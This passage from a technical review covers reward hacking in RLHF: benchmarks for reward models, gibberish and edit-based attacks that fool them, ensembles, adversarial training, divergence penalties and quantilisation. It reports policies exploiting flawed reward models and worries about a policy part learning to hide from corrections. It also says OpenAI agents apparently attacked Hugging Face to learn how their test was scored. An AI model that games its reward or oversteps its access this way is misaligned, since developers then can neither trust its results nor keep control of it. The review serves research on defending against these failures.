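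Later work on Go gives some reason for concern. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways of defending Go programs. The defences stopped known attacks, but new kinds of attack defeated them. In the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, however, continuing feedback kept pace with the exploits, though those agents were much weaker than current systems.

Gleave expects human feedback to be too slow when developers train a system to do something that people can't. RLHF mostly brings out abilities that a language model already has, which takes little training. Teaching a new ability could take so many training steps that people couldn't provide fresh judgements quickly enough. The speaker in *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also expects problems such as reward hacking to be worse in agents trained with large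 amounts of reinforcement learning.

Gleave and Greenblatt also disagreed about whether a temporary exploit has lasting effects on the policy. Gleave feared that rewarding bad behaviour for a while could create a part of the policy that works against its developers, and that later corrections might teach this part to hide instead of removing it. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect that, and thought the effects would be mostly harmless. Neither proposed an experiment that would settle the question. One possible remedy is to return the policy to an earlier version after every correction, then retrain it with the improved reward model. Gleave and McLean point out that the reward model would then only have to avoid being exploited in the same way twice.

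Greenblatt also suggested that DPO might remove the difficulty, because it has no separate reward model to exploit. Gleave suspected that the problem would remain, but implicitly. Rafailov and colleagues later found overoptimisation in experiments with DPO, which supports Gleave's view.

### Whether the agent should pursue the score at all

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that safety doesn't have to depend on a grader that withstands attack. An agent whose goal is to produce plans that a grader rates highly has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. The grader must then be right about every plan the agent can think of, which Turner considers hopeless.

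Turner illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about her opinion of how hard the child works, or about working hard itself. A child who cares about her opinion gains by deceiving her, while a child who cares about working hard gains nothing from it, even if the mother is easy to deceive. The child's motives also don't have to be perfect. One child may care a little more about grades and another about learning, and both will probably do well.

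An agent of the second sort would also have a reason to protect its own judgement. In another of Turner's examples, an agent that cares about making diamonds can foresee that a plan which merely tricks it into expecting diamonds will produce few of them, so it avoids such plans. The learned reward then only shapes the agent's motives during training, so it has to give sensible scores to what the agent actually does in that period, not to everything a planner might imagine.

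Turner disputes the scenario in which a planning agent causes irreversible harm before anyone can correct its reward model, because that scenario assumes an agent whose only goal is the score. His argument depends on training being able to produce the intended motives and keep them in place. Critics answered that the comparison is uneven because a perfect grader would be safe too, and a capable agent with slightly wrong motives may pursue the wrong thing just as effectively as another agent would fool a faulty grader.

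The argument also doesn't cover errors that training exploits without the policy intending it. Best-of-*n* sampling doesn't change the policy or its motives, but it still selects overrated answers. The policies Gao and colleagues tested overoptimised even though the researchers thought they were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Good motives would have to form while the policy was already under this pressure. OpenAI agents apparently attacked Hugging Face to learn how their test was scored, which suggests that training doesn't reliably produce good motives.

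## Testing and training reward models for robustness

Developers cannot check a reward model on every answer a policy might find, so they test it on a sample and try to fix the faults they find. The usual benchmark scores are a poor guide to what happens when a policy trains against the reward model, but better-designed tests are much more informative. Several remedies work against the faults they were designed to fix, and some also lead to better policies. There is far less evidence that these remedies protect against faults nobody has looked for.

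### What an accuracy benchmark measures

A benchmark for reward models is a set of prompts with answers whose correct ranking is known. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unused questions that people had asked chatbots. Most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model passes if it scores the right one highest.

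With four answers to choose from, guessing would succeed 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are only two. Choosing from four is also harder for good reward models. A model that scores the right answer above any single wrong one 90% of the time would pick the right answer out of four only 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

The benchmark covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. A sixth part, called Ties, uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally, and both well above any wrong answer. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six parts.

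Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first version of RewardBench. The best model in the 2025 paper averaged 77%, and the highest score any leading model achieved on precise instructions was 55%.

### How well the scores predict the trained policy

The most direct way to test a reward model is to train a policy against it and have people judge the result. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) did this once to find out which cheaper measures to trust, but they consider it far too expensive for routine use.

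Malik and colleagues tested whether their benchmark predicts how well reward models perform in their two common uses, selecting answers and training policies. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on seven sets of tasks, and benchmark scores correlated strongly with the results (Pearson correlation 0.87). They also trained policies against 17 reward models with PPO. Reward models with very low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones.

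Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. These models had started from a different language model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the highest-scoring model's training recipe instead of downloading the model itself.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, investigated which kind of test gives better warning. They used school mathematics, where nobody disputes which answers are correct, and 14 public reward models. For each one, they measured how far its scores and the true results moved apart in best-of-*n* sampling with up to 1,024 answers:

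$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k |f(d)-g(d)|\,\mathrm{d}d}{\int_0^k f(d)\,\mathrm{d}d}.$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, *k* is the largest distance tested, *f* is the true reward, and *g* is the reward model's score. Suppose *f* is *d* − 0.2*d*², as in an earlier example, *g* is *d*, and *k* is 2.5. Then γ is 0.5, whereas a perfect reward model would have a γ of 0.

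This measure predicted the results of PPO training well, but it takes more than 500,000 model runs per reward model. Kim and colleagues therefore compared 16 cheaper tests by how much of the variation in γ they explained. The table gives six of them, for two different policies:

| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Variation explained, maths policy | Variation explained, general policy |
|---|---|---|---|
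| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 before RLHF | 3% | 1% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from GPT-4 before RLHF | 18% | 12% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, in three styles | 21% | 7% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | 82% | 60% |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | 94% | 80% |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | 94% | 84% |

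The first row shows the design of the mathematics part of the original RewardBench. Its human solutions averaged 219 tokens and its machine-written solutions 407, so a reward model's length bias could affect its result more than its ability to judge mathematics. Variety among the wrong answers mattered most. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* supports this with a different finding, that a fixed labelling budget is better spent on more answers per prompt than on more prompts.

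The tests that tracked γ most closely were not the best predictors of PPO results. One test explained nearly 90% of the variation in γ but only 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained over 83% of the variation in PPO results. Kim and colleagues call this a new case of Goodhart's law and recommend using γ as a check on a benchmark, not as its target. With only 14 reward models, chance could explain the gap between 74% and 83%, but it could hardly explain the gap between 3% and 94%.

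The approach also worked for programming. For safety, the relationship with best-of-16 results was too unstable to reach statistical significance.

### High scores for meaningless text

Even a varied benchmark contains only answers that somebody chose to include. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) instead searched for text that a reward model overrates. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as its only feedback, and let it produce text that wasn't natural language at all.

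They ran two versions of the search against two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, each with about 8 billion parameters. The one built on Meta's Llama had ranked first on RewardBench 2. The other was built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These were the average scores:

| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
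| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| First version of the search | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Second version of the search | 43.8 | 14.8 |

Between 93% and 100% of the texts outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, depending on the search and the reward model. On a prompt for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, GPT-5's story scored 30.63, while a jumble of programming terms and scraps of several languages scored 43.75.

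Random tokens scored low, so these reward models do not give high scores to just any nonsense. The search had to find particular patterns, which a quick inspection could miss. When the researchers cut the texts from one version of the search to their first 1,792 tokens, the Llama-based model gave them an average score of about 7. At the full 2,048 tokens, the average was above 30.

A policy trained on this score alone therefore ended up writing gibberish. Ordinary RLHF is less likely to produce gibberish, because the search had no KL penalty and the researchers had deliberately steered it out of natural language. If a reference policy gave each of 2,048 tokens a one-in-a-thousand chance, the whole text would have a log-probability of about −14,000. A score 26 points above that of GPT-5's answer would outweigh the resulting penalty only if the penalty weight τ were below about 0.002. Language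 models predict repetition easily, so the actual penalty may be much smaller.

The study thus shows that a top-ranked reward model can make enormous errors and that a search can find them using only the model's scores. This result does not show how close the texts that trigger such errors are to ordinary language. Zhang, Huo and colleagues leave defences to future work, but suggest adding the texts they found to the reward model's training data.

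### Combining several reward models

One of the older remedies is to train *k* reward models on the same comparisons and combine their scores. If *r*ᵢ is the score from model *i* and *r̄* is the average, the common choices are

$$\bar r,\qquad \min_i r_i,\qquad \bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

The last of these subtracts a penalty for disagreement, with λ setting its weight. Suppose three reward models score three answers, and λ is 0.5:

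| Answer | Scores | Average | Minimum | Average with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Odd | 6, 5, 1 | 4 | 1 | 1.7 |
| Padded | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The average ranks the odd answer above the plain one, while the minimum and the penalised average rank the plain one higher. All three rules rank the padded answer first, whether or not it is the best.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using the set-up of Gao and colleagues, where a large "gold" model supplies the true reward. With best-of-*n* sampling, the minimum and the penalised average practically eliminated overoptimisation. With reinforcement learning, both rules reduced it, and a small KL penalty prevented the remaining overoptimisation.

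Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more cautious conclusion later that year. Ensembles worked better when their members had separate initial training runs than when they differed only in the last stage of training, but every member still had the bias toward lists described earlier. The members were trained on the same comparisons and used the same kind of network, so disagreement between them cannot reveal mistakes that come from the data or the network.

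Later work has tried to run ensembles with fewer resources. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives all the members one shared network and adds a separate scoring layer for each, which saves a great deal of memory with little loss of performance. Because the members differ only in their scoring layers, they seem likely to share more errors. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) still lists ensembles as a practical way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty.

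### Training on adversarial examples

Disagreement between reward models can also supply new training examples. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) discusses a 2025 method called Adv-RM. It trains an attacking policy to write poor answers that the target reward model scores highly and other reward models do not, then adds those answers to the target's training data. This method would also miss an answer that all the reward models overrate.

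Tamber and colleagues instead damage existing answers. One type of attack makes crude edits to a rejected answer, such as deleting characters or swapping words, until the answer outscores the chosen one. Another uses the reward model's gradients to pick which tokens to replace. A third inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score goes up.

During training, they make one such change to each answer *y*, which gives *y′*, and penalise any rise in the score:

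$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{BT}}+w\,\max\big(0,\;r(x,y')-r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

Here L_BT is the usual loss on comparisons and *w* sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the damaged text scores no higher than the original. The strongest version combined these attacks with small shifts in the numbers that represent each token, chosen to make the reward model's task harder.

The researchers attacked a reward model with 3 billion parameters on 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, allowing up to 512 rounds of edits:

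| Attack | Success before adversarial training | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Crude edits | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Gradient-guided replacements | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Inserted sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% |

Attacks with edits still succeeded more than half the time, partly because the budget was so large, but they needed nearly three times as many rounds on average. The reward model's average accuracy on ordinary comparisons barely changed, from 63.3% to 62.9%. The 2025 paper *reWordBench* recommends training reward models to give paraphrases similar scores, but this training hardly helped against these attacks. Crude edits, for example, still succeeded 92.7% of the time.

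Adversarially training the reward model modestly improved the policies trained against it. Tamber and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters against reward models with and without adversarial training, and had Gemini 3 Flash compare the answers. With the weaker of two KL penalties, the judge preferred the policy from the adversarially trained reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the other policy in 42.6%. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The policies from adversarially trained reward models also tended to stay closer to their starting point, as expected if they had fewer errors to exploit. However, the judge was a language model and may share some of the reward models' biases.

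*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) uses the policy's internal activity to detect faults in the reward model. In one of its examples, a reward model had learned to favour answers that contain apologies. The policy's internal activity looked different when it produced overoptimised answers, so the method passes information about that activity to the reward model and keeps adjusting the scores as the policy changes. The paper illustrates this difference with eight overoptimised answers and eight normal ones, which is little evidence that the method can detect overoptimisation in general.

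### Keeping scores from becoming extreme

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, look for the cause of overrated answers in the way the score is calculated. A reward model turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, the vector *h*, and its last layer multiplies that by a vector of weights *w*:

$$r(x,y)=w^{\top}h(x,y)=\|w\|\,\|h(x,y)\|\cos\theta,$$

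where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The Bradley-Terry loss always falls a little further when the gap between a chosen and a rejected answer widens, and lengthening *h* is one way to widen it. Hong and colleagues conclude that standard training makes these lengths vary too much, and that this is the main reason reward models do badly on unfamiliar inputs.

Their remedy adds a penalty when the scores in a training batch do not sum to zero. Comparisons only constrain the differences between scores, so the model can shift all its scores to satisfy the penalty without changing any ranking. A single extreme score moves the sum away from zero and is penalized, but two extreme scores with opposite signs can cancel out.

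Hong and colleagues tested the method on familiar and new prompts, each with answers from familiar and new language models. It beat the standard loss in all four conditions. It also added more than 5% to the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the harder tasks of another benchmark, RM-Bench. A policy trained against the improved reward model wrote answers that were 40% shorter, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers, rose by 7%. This suggests that the improved reward model rewarded padding less.

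The penalty discourages extreme scores without any information about which answers deserve them, so a mild overestimate can still win.

### Separating quality from incidental cues

The method that Yang and colleagues propose tries to keep cues such as length out of the score altogether. It divides the reward model's internal representation *h* into two smaller parts. One is supposed to hold what matters for quality, and the other everything else. Training then pursues several aims at once:

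- The score depends only on the quality part, and has to predict people's choices.
- A limit on how much information the quality part can hold discourages it from keeping irrelevant detail.
- A second predictor tries to guess people's choices from the other part, while the rest of the network learns to make that impossible.
- The two parts together must allow the network to reconstruct *h*, so that it cannot simply discard information.

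The researchers compared the result with a standard reward model and two earlier alternatives, called GoalRM and InfoRM. They trained a policy against each on mathematics problems:

| Reward model | Accuracy on comparisons | Correct final answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 66.9% |
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% |
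| Two-part model | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM scored less than two points below the standard model on comparisons, but the policy trained with it did far worse than the initial policy. InfoRM's predicted reward and the true results diverged sharply during training.

The two-part model's policy also beat the standard model's in dialogue, winning 54.8% of comparisons judged by another language model, Qwen3-Max, and losing 12.1%, with ties in the rest. In the earlier test with the planted phrase "Sure, here is the response:", the two-part model's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, far less than the standard model's.

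It is not obvious why the method resists the phrase. The network is not given labels for incidental features, and in the altered training data the phrase did help predict people's choices. The loss on comparisons therefore rewards keeping the phrase in the quality part, and the second predictor pushes it out of the other part. The limit on information may remove the phrase, but it cannot distinguish a misleading cue from a subtle sign of quality. The method worked in the experiment, but its design does not guarantee that it will work for other cues.

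### Editing the scoring layer

All the remedies so far require training a reward model. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) instead change only the weights of the model's last layer. They first built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a "hacked" one that contains a deliberate fault. The pairs cover 13 patterns, including fake authority, missing steps in an argument, removed caveats, answers to a slightly different question, and polished writing that hides an error.

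Of these pairs, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys prepared the questions and sound answers with help from language models, GPT-5-mini wrote the faulty versions, and three law students reviewed them. The faulty answers were on average only 1% longer than the sound ones, so length did little to distinguish them. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark.

Eight public reward models scored the sound answer higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but each had at least one serious weakness. One model with 3 billion parameters scored the sound answer higher in only 21% of the pairs where the faulty version had its caveats removed.

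To repair a reward model, the researchers choose the three or four professional patterns on which it does worst. For each pattern, they take the training pairs that fool the model and calculate the average difference between the internal vectors of the faulty and the sound answers. These differences are directions along which the model mistakes a fault for quality. If *P* is the projection onto all those directions together, the new weights are

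$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\alpha P w,$$

where α sets the strength of the edit. In a simple case with two features, let the weights be 2 and 1, and suppose a faulty answer has 0.2 less of the first feature and 1 more of the second. It then scores 0.6 too high in comparison with the sound answer. Removing the second feature with α = 1 leaves weights of 2 and 0, and the faulty answer scores 0.4 lower than the sound one.

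In the experiments, the selected α ranged from 1.1 to 2.5 across the eight models. Because α was always above 1, the edited models lowered the scores of answers with the suspicious features instead of only removing the directions' effect. This could penalise a good answer that shares those features, such as one that is confident for good reason.

Liu, Bo and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points on the targeted patterns, but their results for the individual models average about 24. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples gained about 7 points. They also write that all eight models improved on the remaining patterns, but their figures show that three declined, by up to 1.9 points. Seven of the eight improved on RM-Bench, but the researchers used RM-Bench results to choose α, which weakens this evidence.

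The method takes few enough resources to repeat whenever someone discovers a new fault. It needs access to the reward model's internal vectors and examples of the fault, and it does not apply to judges that write out their verdicts. Nobody trained a policy against the edited models in this study, so it is unknown whether a policy would learn to exploit other errors instead.

### Failures of a kind unseen in training

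A developer who trains a reward model on examples of one fault and then tests it on more examples of that fault learns little about how the model will handle a different fault. In the clearest test of this, Tamber and colleagues left one type of attack out of the training for the strongest version of their reward model. In this attack, a language model suggests plausible replacements for words. It succeeded 99.3% of the time against the ordinary reward model and 97.0% of the time against the adversarially trained one. The attack needed more rounds of edits after adversarial training, 83 on average instead of 49, so some of the protection carried over.

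HARVE's benchmark allows a similar check, because the researchers derived none of the edit's directions from its general-purpose pairs. Averaged over the eight models, the edit raised the share of correct preferences from 66.8% to 72.5% on pairs where the worse response answered the wrong question, but lowered it from 79.8% to 78.7% on pairs where the worse response hid an error in polished writing.

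The other tests varied the inputs more than the kind of failure. Hong and colleagues used prompts and language models that were new to the reward model, but their test answers did not come from a policy that had learned to exploit it. Yang and colleagues planted a phrase that was also in the training data in their test answers. Their two-part model ranked answers from other datasets more accurately than the standard model, by 2.6 points in both mathematics and dialogue, but those datasets did not isolate any new type of error.

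Training a policy with a reward model is a more open-ended test, since the policy may find faults that nobody listed. Adversarial training, the penalty on batch totals and the two-part model each led to better policies, which gives them some support. But the researchers measured average quality, mostly with automatic judges, so they could easily have missed rare but severe failures.

A stricter test would keep a whole class of failures out of training, run a new search against the repaired reward model, and examine the worst answers of a policy trained with that model. None of these studies did all three, and none ran the search for meaningless text on a reward model it had repaired.

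## Limiting the optimiser and continuing human feedback

A developer who cannot find every fault in a reward model can still restrict what a policy does with it. One approach keeps the policy close to behaviour whose quality people already know, but gives up some of the improvement training could bring. Another lets the policy change and keeps asking people about its new behaviour, but this takes human time and works only while people can still correct mistakes.

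### What a KL penalty leaves free

The usual restriction on the optimiser is a KL penalty, which limits changes in the probabilities of a policy's actions. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had the same effect on the true reward as stopping training early. In a long task, a small change in the action probabilities can still greatly change the outcome.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps, and at each step the starting policy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing lasting damage. The chance of damage over the whole task is about 10%. If training raises the chance per step to 1 in 1,000, the KL divergence at each step is only 0.0014 nats, but the chance of damage over the task rises to 63%.

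*Correlated Proxies* gives the example of a policy that controls the insulin of a simulated patient with diabetes and whose reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the starting policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The paper also proves that for almost any penalty on changes in action probabilities, however strong, there is a task in which some policy beats the starting policy on the penalised objective but has a lower true reward.

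This problem does not arise when a chatbot's task ends after one answer. Even then, the penalty discourages any answer the starting policy rarely gives, whether good or bad. It makes a first disaster less likely, but a high enough score can outweigh the penalty.

### Penalising changes in the situations visited

*Correlated Proxies* instead proposes penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches as well as in its actions. The paper calls a reward a correlated proxy if its scores have a positive correlation *r* with the true rewards over the situations and actions that a starting policy produces. The scores may be wrong by any amount elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the starting policy.

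Let *F*^π(*s*, *a*) again be how often policy π takes action *a* in situation *s*, now scaled so that the frequencies add up to 1. Let π₀ be the starting policy, *J* the average true reward and *Ĵ* the average score, with σ and σ̂ the standard deviations of the true reward and the score under π₀. If π does nothing that π₀ never does, then

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_0)}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{F^{\pi}}\!\left[\frac{F^{\pi}(s,a)}{F^{\pi_0}(s,a)}-1\right].$$

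The χ² (chi-squared) divergence measures how much more often the new policy reaches the situations it visits than the old policy did. It rises far more than KL divergence when something very rare becomes more common. In the earlier heavy-tailed reward example, the KL divergence was only 0.0006 nats, but χ² is about 25.

For example, suppose a chatbot's scores are normally distributed and *r* is 0.8. A policy that gives only the top-scoring half of the usual answers gains 0.80 standard deviations in score, with a χ² of 1. The true reward must then rise by at least (0.80 − 0.60)/0.8, or 0.25 standard deviations. A policy that gives only the top 1% gains 2.67 standard deviations in score, but χ² is 99 and the bound falls to −4.1 standard deviations, so the theorem no longer rules out a large loss of true reward.

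Nobody can calculate χ² directly for a complex task. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to tell the two policies' situations apart and used its output as the penalty. They tested five tasks, including the tomato game, in which a robot that should water plants can score by standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

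| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | Best penalty on actions | Best penalty on situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomato game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as for actions |

Penalties on actions prevented the collapse on every task, but they barely improved results on the pandemic task and did not improve them on the glucose task. The comparison somewhat favours penalties on situations, because the researchers tried four versions of them and only two of the penalties on actions. They also reported each method's results at its best penalty strength, which a developer could not identify without the true reward. For the chatbot, the χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller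 than the variation between runs.

A policy under this penalty has to forgo good situations that the starting policy never reaches. The paper also constructs tasks in which a policy within the starting policy's range improves both rewards, yet the bound cannot rise above zero. The classifier learns from situations the policy has already visited. This is harmless in a simulator, but in the real world the policy may make an irreversible mistake before the classifier learns to recognise the danger.

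### Cautious selection among sampled answers

In best-of-*n* sampling, *n* determines both how many answers the developer can choose from and how strongly the selection exploits the reward model's errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) show why this is a problem in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. Let ε² be the reward model's average squared error over the starting policy's answers. If all the error is in answers that the policy produces 1/*n* of the time, each of them can be wrong by √*n* · ε, and *n* draws will probably include one. With ε = 0.01, the possible error is 0.1 for 100 draws and 1 for 10,000, which is the whole range if rewards run from 0 to 1.

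Their remedy has a separate setting for caution, β. The software draws *n* answers and finds a cut-off λ at which the average of max(0, (*r̂* − λ)/β) over those answers is 1, where *r̂* is an answer's score. It then goes through a set of answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. The first accepted answer is the result. With enough draws, this approximates

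$$\pi(y|x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

which is the exact solution when χ² replaces KL divergence in the penalty. An answer's probability now grows in proportion to its score above the cut-off instead of exponentially.

The KL solution and the cautious rule differ little on ordinary answers. If two equally common answers score 1 and 0.9, the KL solution with τ = 0.1 gives the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, and the cautious rule with β = 0.1 does so 75% of the time. They differ far more on the earlier harmful answer, which the starting policy gives once in a million attempts and which scores 2.69 while all others score 1. The KL solution gives that answer 96% of the time, whereas the cautious rule gives it about 18 times in a million.

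Huang and colleagues prove that, if the developer sets β well, the loss compared with a good policy π* is at most a constant times √*C* · ε. The coverage *C* is the average of π*(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*) over the good policy's answers. No method can guarantee a much smaller loss from the same information, and, unlike with best-of-*n*, drawing more answers never pushes the loss above the bound.

In the experiments, a small language model answered mathematics and science questions, and four reward models each selected from up to 8,192 answers. With the weakest reward model, best-of-*n* lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% compared with taking a single answer, while the cautious rule raised it by 0.9%. The cautious rule had the higher average in eight of the 12 combinations of task and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers also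 used the best β for each case.

The cautious rule limits how much more likely any answer can become, so it gives up brilliant answers that the starting policy almost never gives. For an answer that appears once in a million attempts, √*C* is 1,000, and the guarantee is meaningless unless ε is tiny. The same limit offers some protection against a first irreversible mistake.

### Choosing at random from the best ordinary actions

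An older proposal sets such a limit directly. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called it quantilisation. The system ranks the actions in some trusted distribution *D*, such as what a competent person might do, by their scores. It then picks at random from the top fraction *q*, keeping their relative frequencies. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, so if *c*(*a*) ≥ 0 is the harm from action *a* and *Q* is the new distribution,

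$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{D}[c].$$

Choosing from the top 1% thus multiplies expected harm by at most 100, whatever errors the scores contain. If ordinary actions cause a disaster once in a billion decisions, the system causes one at most once in ten million. Best-of-100 sampling has the same limit, because an answer's chance of being among 100 draws is at most 100 times its usual chance. But with normally distributed scores, the quantiliser's average score is slightly higher, at 2.67 standard deviations above the mean compared with 2.51 for best-of-100. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, states that quantilisation is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on harm.

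*Embedded Agency* compares quantilisation to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is probably safe even though nobody has checked any particular apple. The paper also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. A language model's own answers are one candidate, but they reproduce harmful habits from the text it was trained on, and quantilisation may make those more frequent too.

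Carey (2019) works out when quantilisation's guarantee holds in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* The paper divides the true reward into a stated part and a hidden part, and assumes that human demonstrations do acceptably well, on average, on the hidden part. Quantilisation gives the best guarantee if there is an upper limit on how much the hidden part can add to the reward. If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, large hidden benefits in the demonstrations could offset large hidden harms, so only pure imitation keeps a guarantee.

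In Carey's three simulated tasks, quantilisers earned more true reward than agents that fully optimised a flawed reward, but they beat plain imitation in only one. In that task, the flawed reward was for making Hopper, a one-legged robot, lean forward, and the fully optimised agent fell over. A quantiliser that copied the top 1% of demonstrations did substantially better than imitation. In the other two tasks, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation, even in a pinball game where the guarantee applied, possibly because the networks only approximated the intended distribution.

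Long tasks weaken the limit. If an agent chooses from the top 1% at every step, a harmful plan that needs three unusual actions in a row can become a million (100³) times as likely. A developer could instead apply the limit to whole plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to repeated decisions, assuming costs are independent, and shows that finding the policy is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimisation.

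Quantilisation can help even if the first mistake is irreversible, provided that ordinary behaviour almost never leads to it, because the bound does not depend on anyone having seen the mistake. However, the system cannot invent anything outside the trusted distribution. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that optimising less hard is probably not worth the drawbacks, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and execution.

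That paper also describes training that never rewards an action for results beyond a fixed time. This gives the agent less reason to prepare an exploit over many steps, but the agent also gets no credit for a useful long-term plan unless a person approves of the early steps.

### Discounting updates that could easily reverse

A developer can also trust some of the reward model's scores more than others during training. Common reinforcement learning algorithms sample a group of answers to each prompt, then make those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the reward model mistakenly scores a bad answer above the average, training makes that answer more likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) gives less weight to answers that a small change in the reward model could move from one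 side of the average to the other.

As before, the score is the product of a weight vector *w* and the answer's internal vector *h*. Answer *j* therefore beats the group average by *A*_j = *w*ᵀ(*h*_j − *h̄*), where *h̄* is the group's average vector. The smallest change in *w* that reverses the sign of *A*_j has length

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|},$$

and the method multiplies the answer's influence on training by 1 − ε/Δ_j, where ε is now the size of change to guard against. Suppose two answers both beat the average by 0.5, but the first lies at a distance of 1 from the average vector and the second at a distance of 10. With ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.8 and −1. Training makes the second answer less likely, even though it scored above the average.

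In tests where a larger model supplied the true rewards, this method had the highest win rate against human-written answers in five of six cases. With the smallest policy, it won 60.0% of comparisons on summaries, compared with 21.0% for ordinary training and 47.0% for the best alternative. In the sixth case, it won 66.0% and an alternative won 78.3%. Its advantage was usually small with the largest models. The researchers chose every method's settings using the larger model's verdicts, which a developer would not have.

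The method adds almost no computing time, but it still needs a KL penalty. When the penalty was very weak, the true reward collapsed with or without the method. Good answers that differ from the rest of their group lose influence along with the bad ones. A large, confident overestimate may keep its influence, because *A*_j is then also large. The method therefore cannot be relied on to prevent a first irreversible mistake.

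### New labels for new behaviour

Ono and colleagues also measured a frozen reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers. As ordinary training moved the policy away from its starting point, accuracy fell towards 50%, no better than chance. With their method it stayed around 60%, which is still poor. Continued labelling addresses the cause of the decline by adding the policy's new behaviour to the reward model's training data.

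Continuing to collect human feedback during training is efficient because optimisation makes the answers that the reward model overrates more common. If the starting policy gives an overrated answer once in a million attempts, people would have to judge about 3 million random answers for a 95% chance of seeing it. Once training has made it half of all answers, they need to judge only five. The next update to the reward model is likely to correct the mistake, as in the Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, where lasting exploitation appeared only after the researchers froze the reward model.

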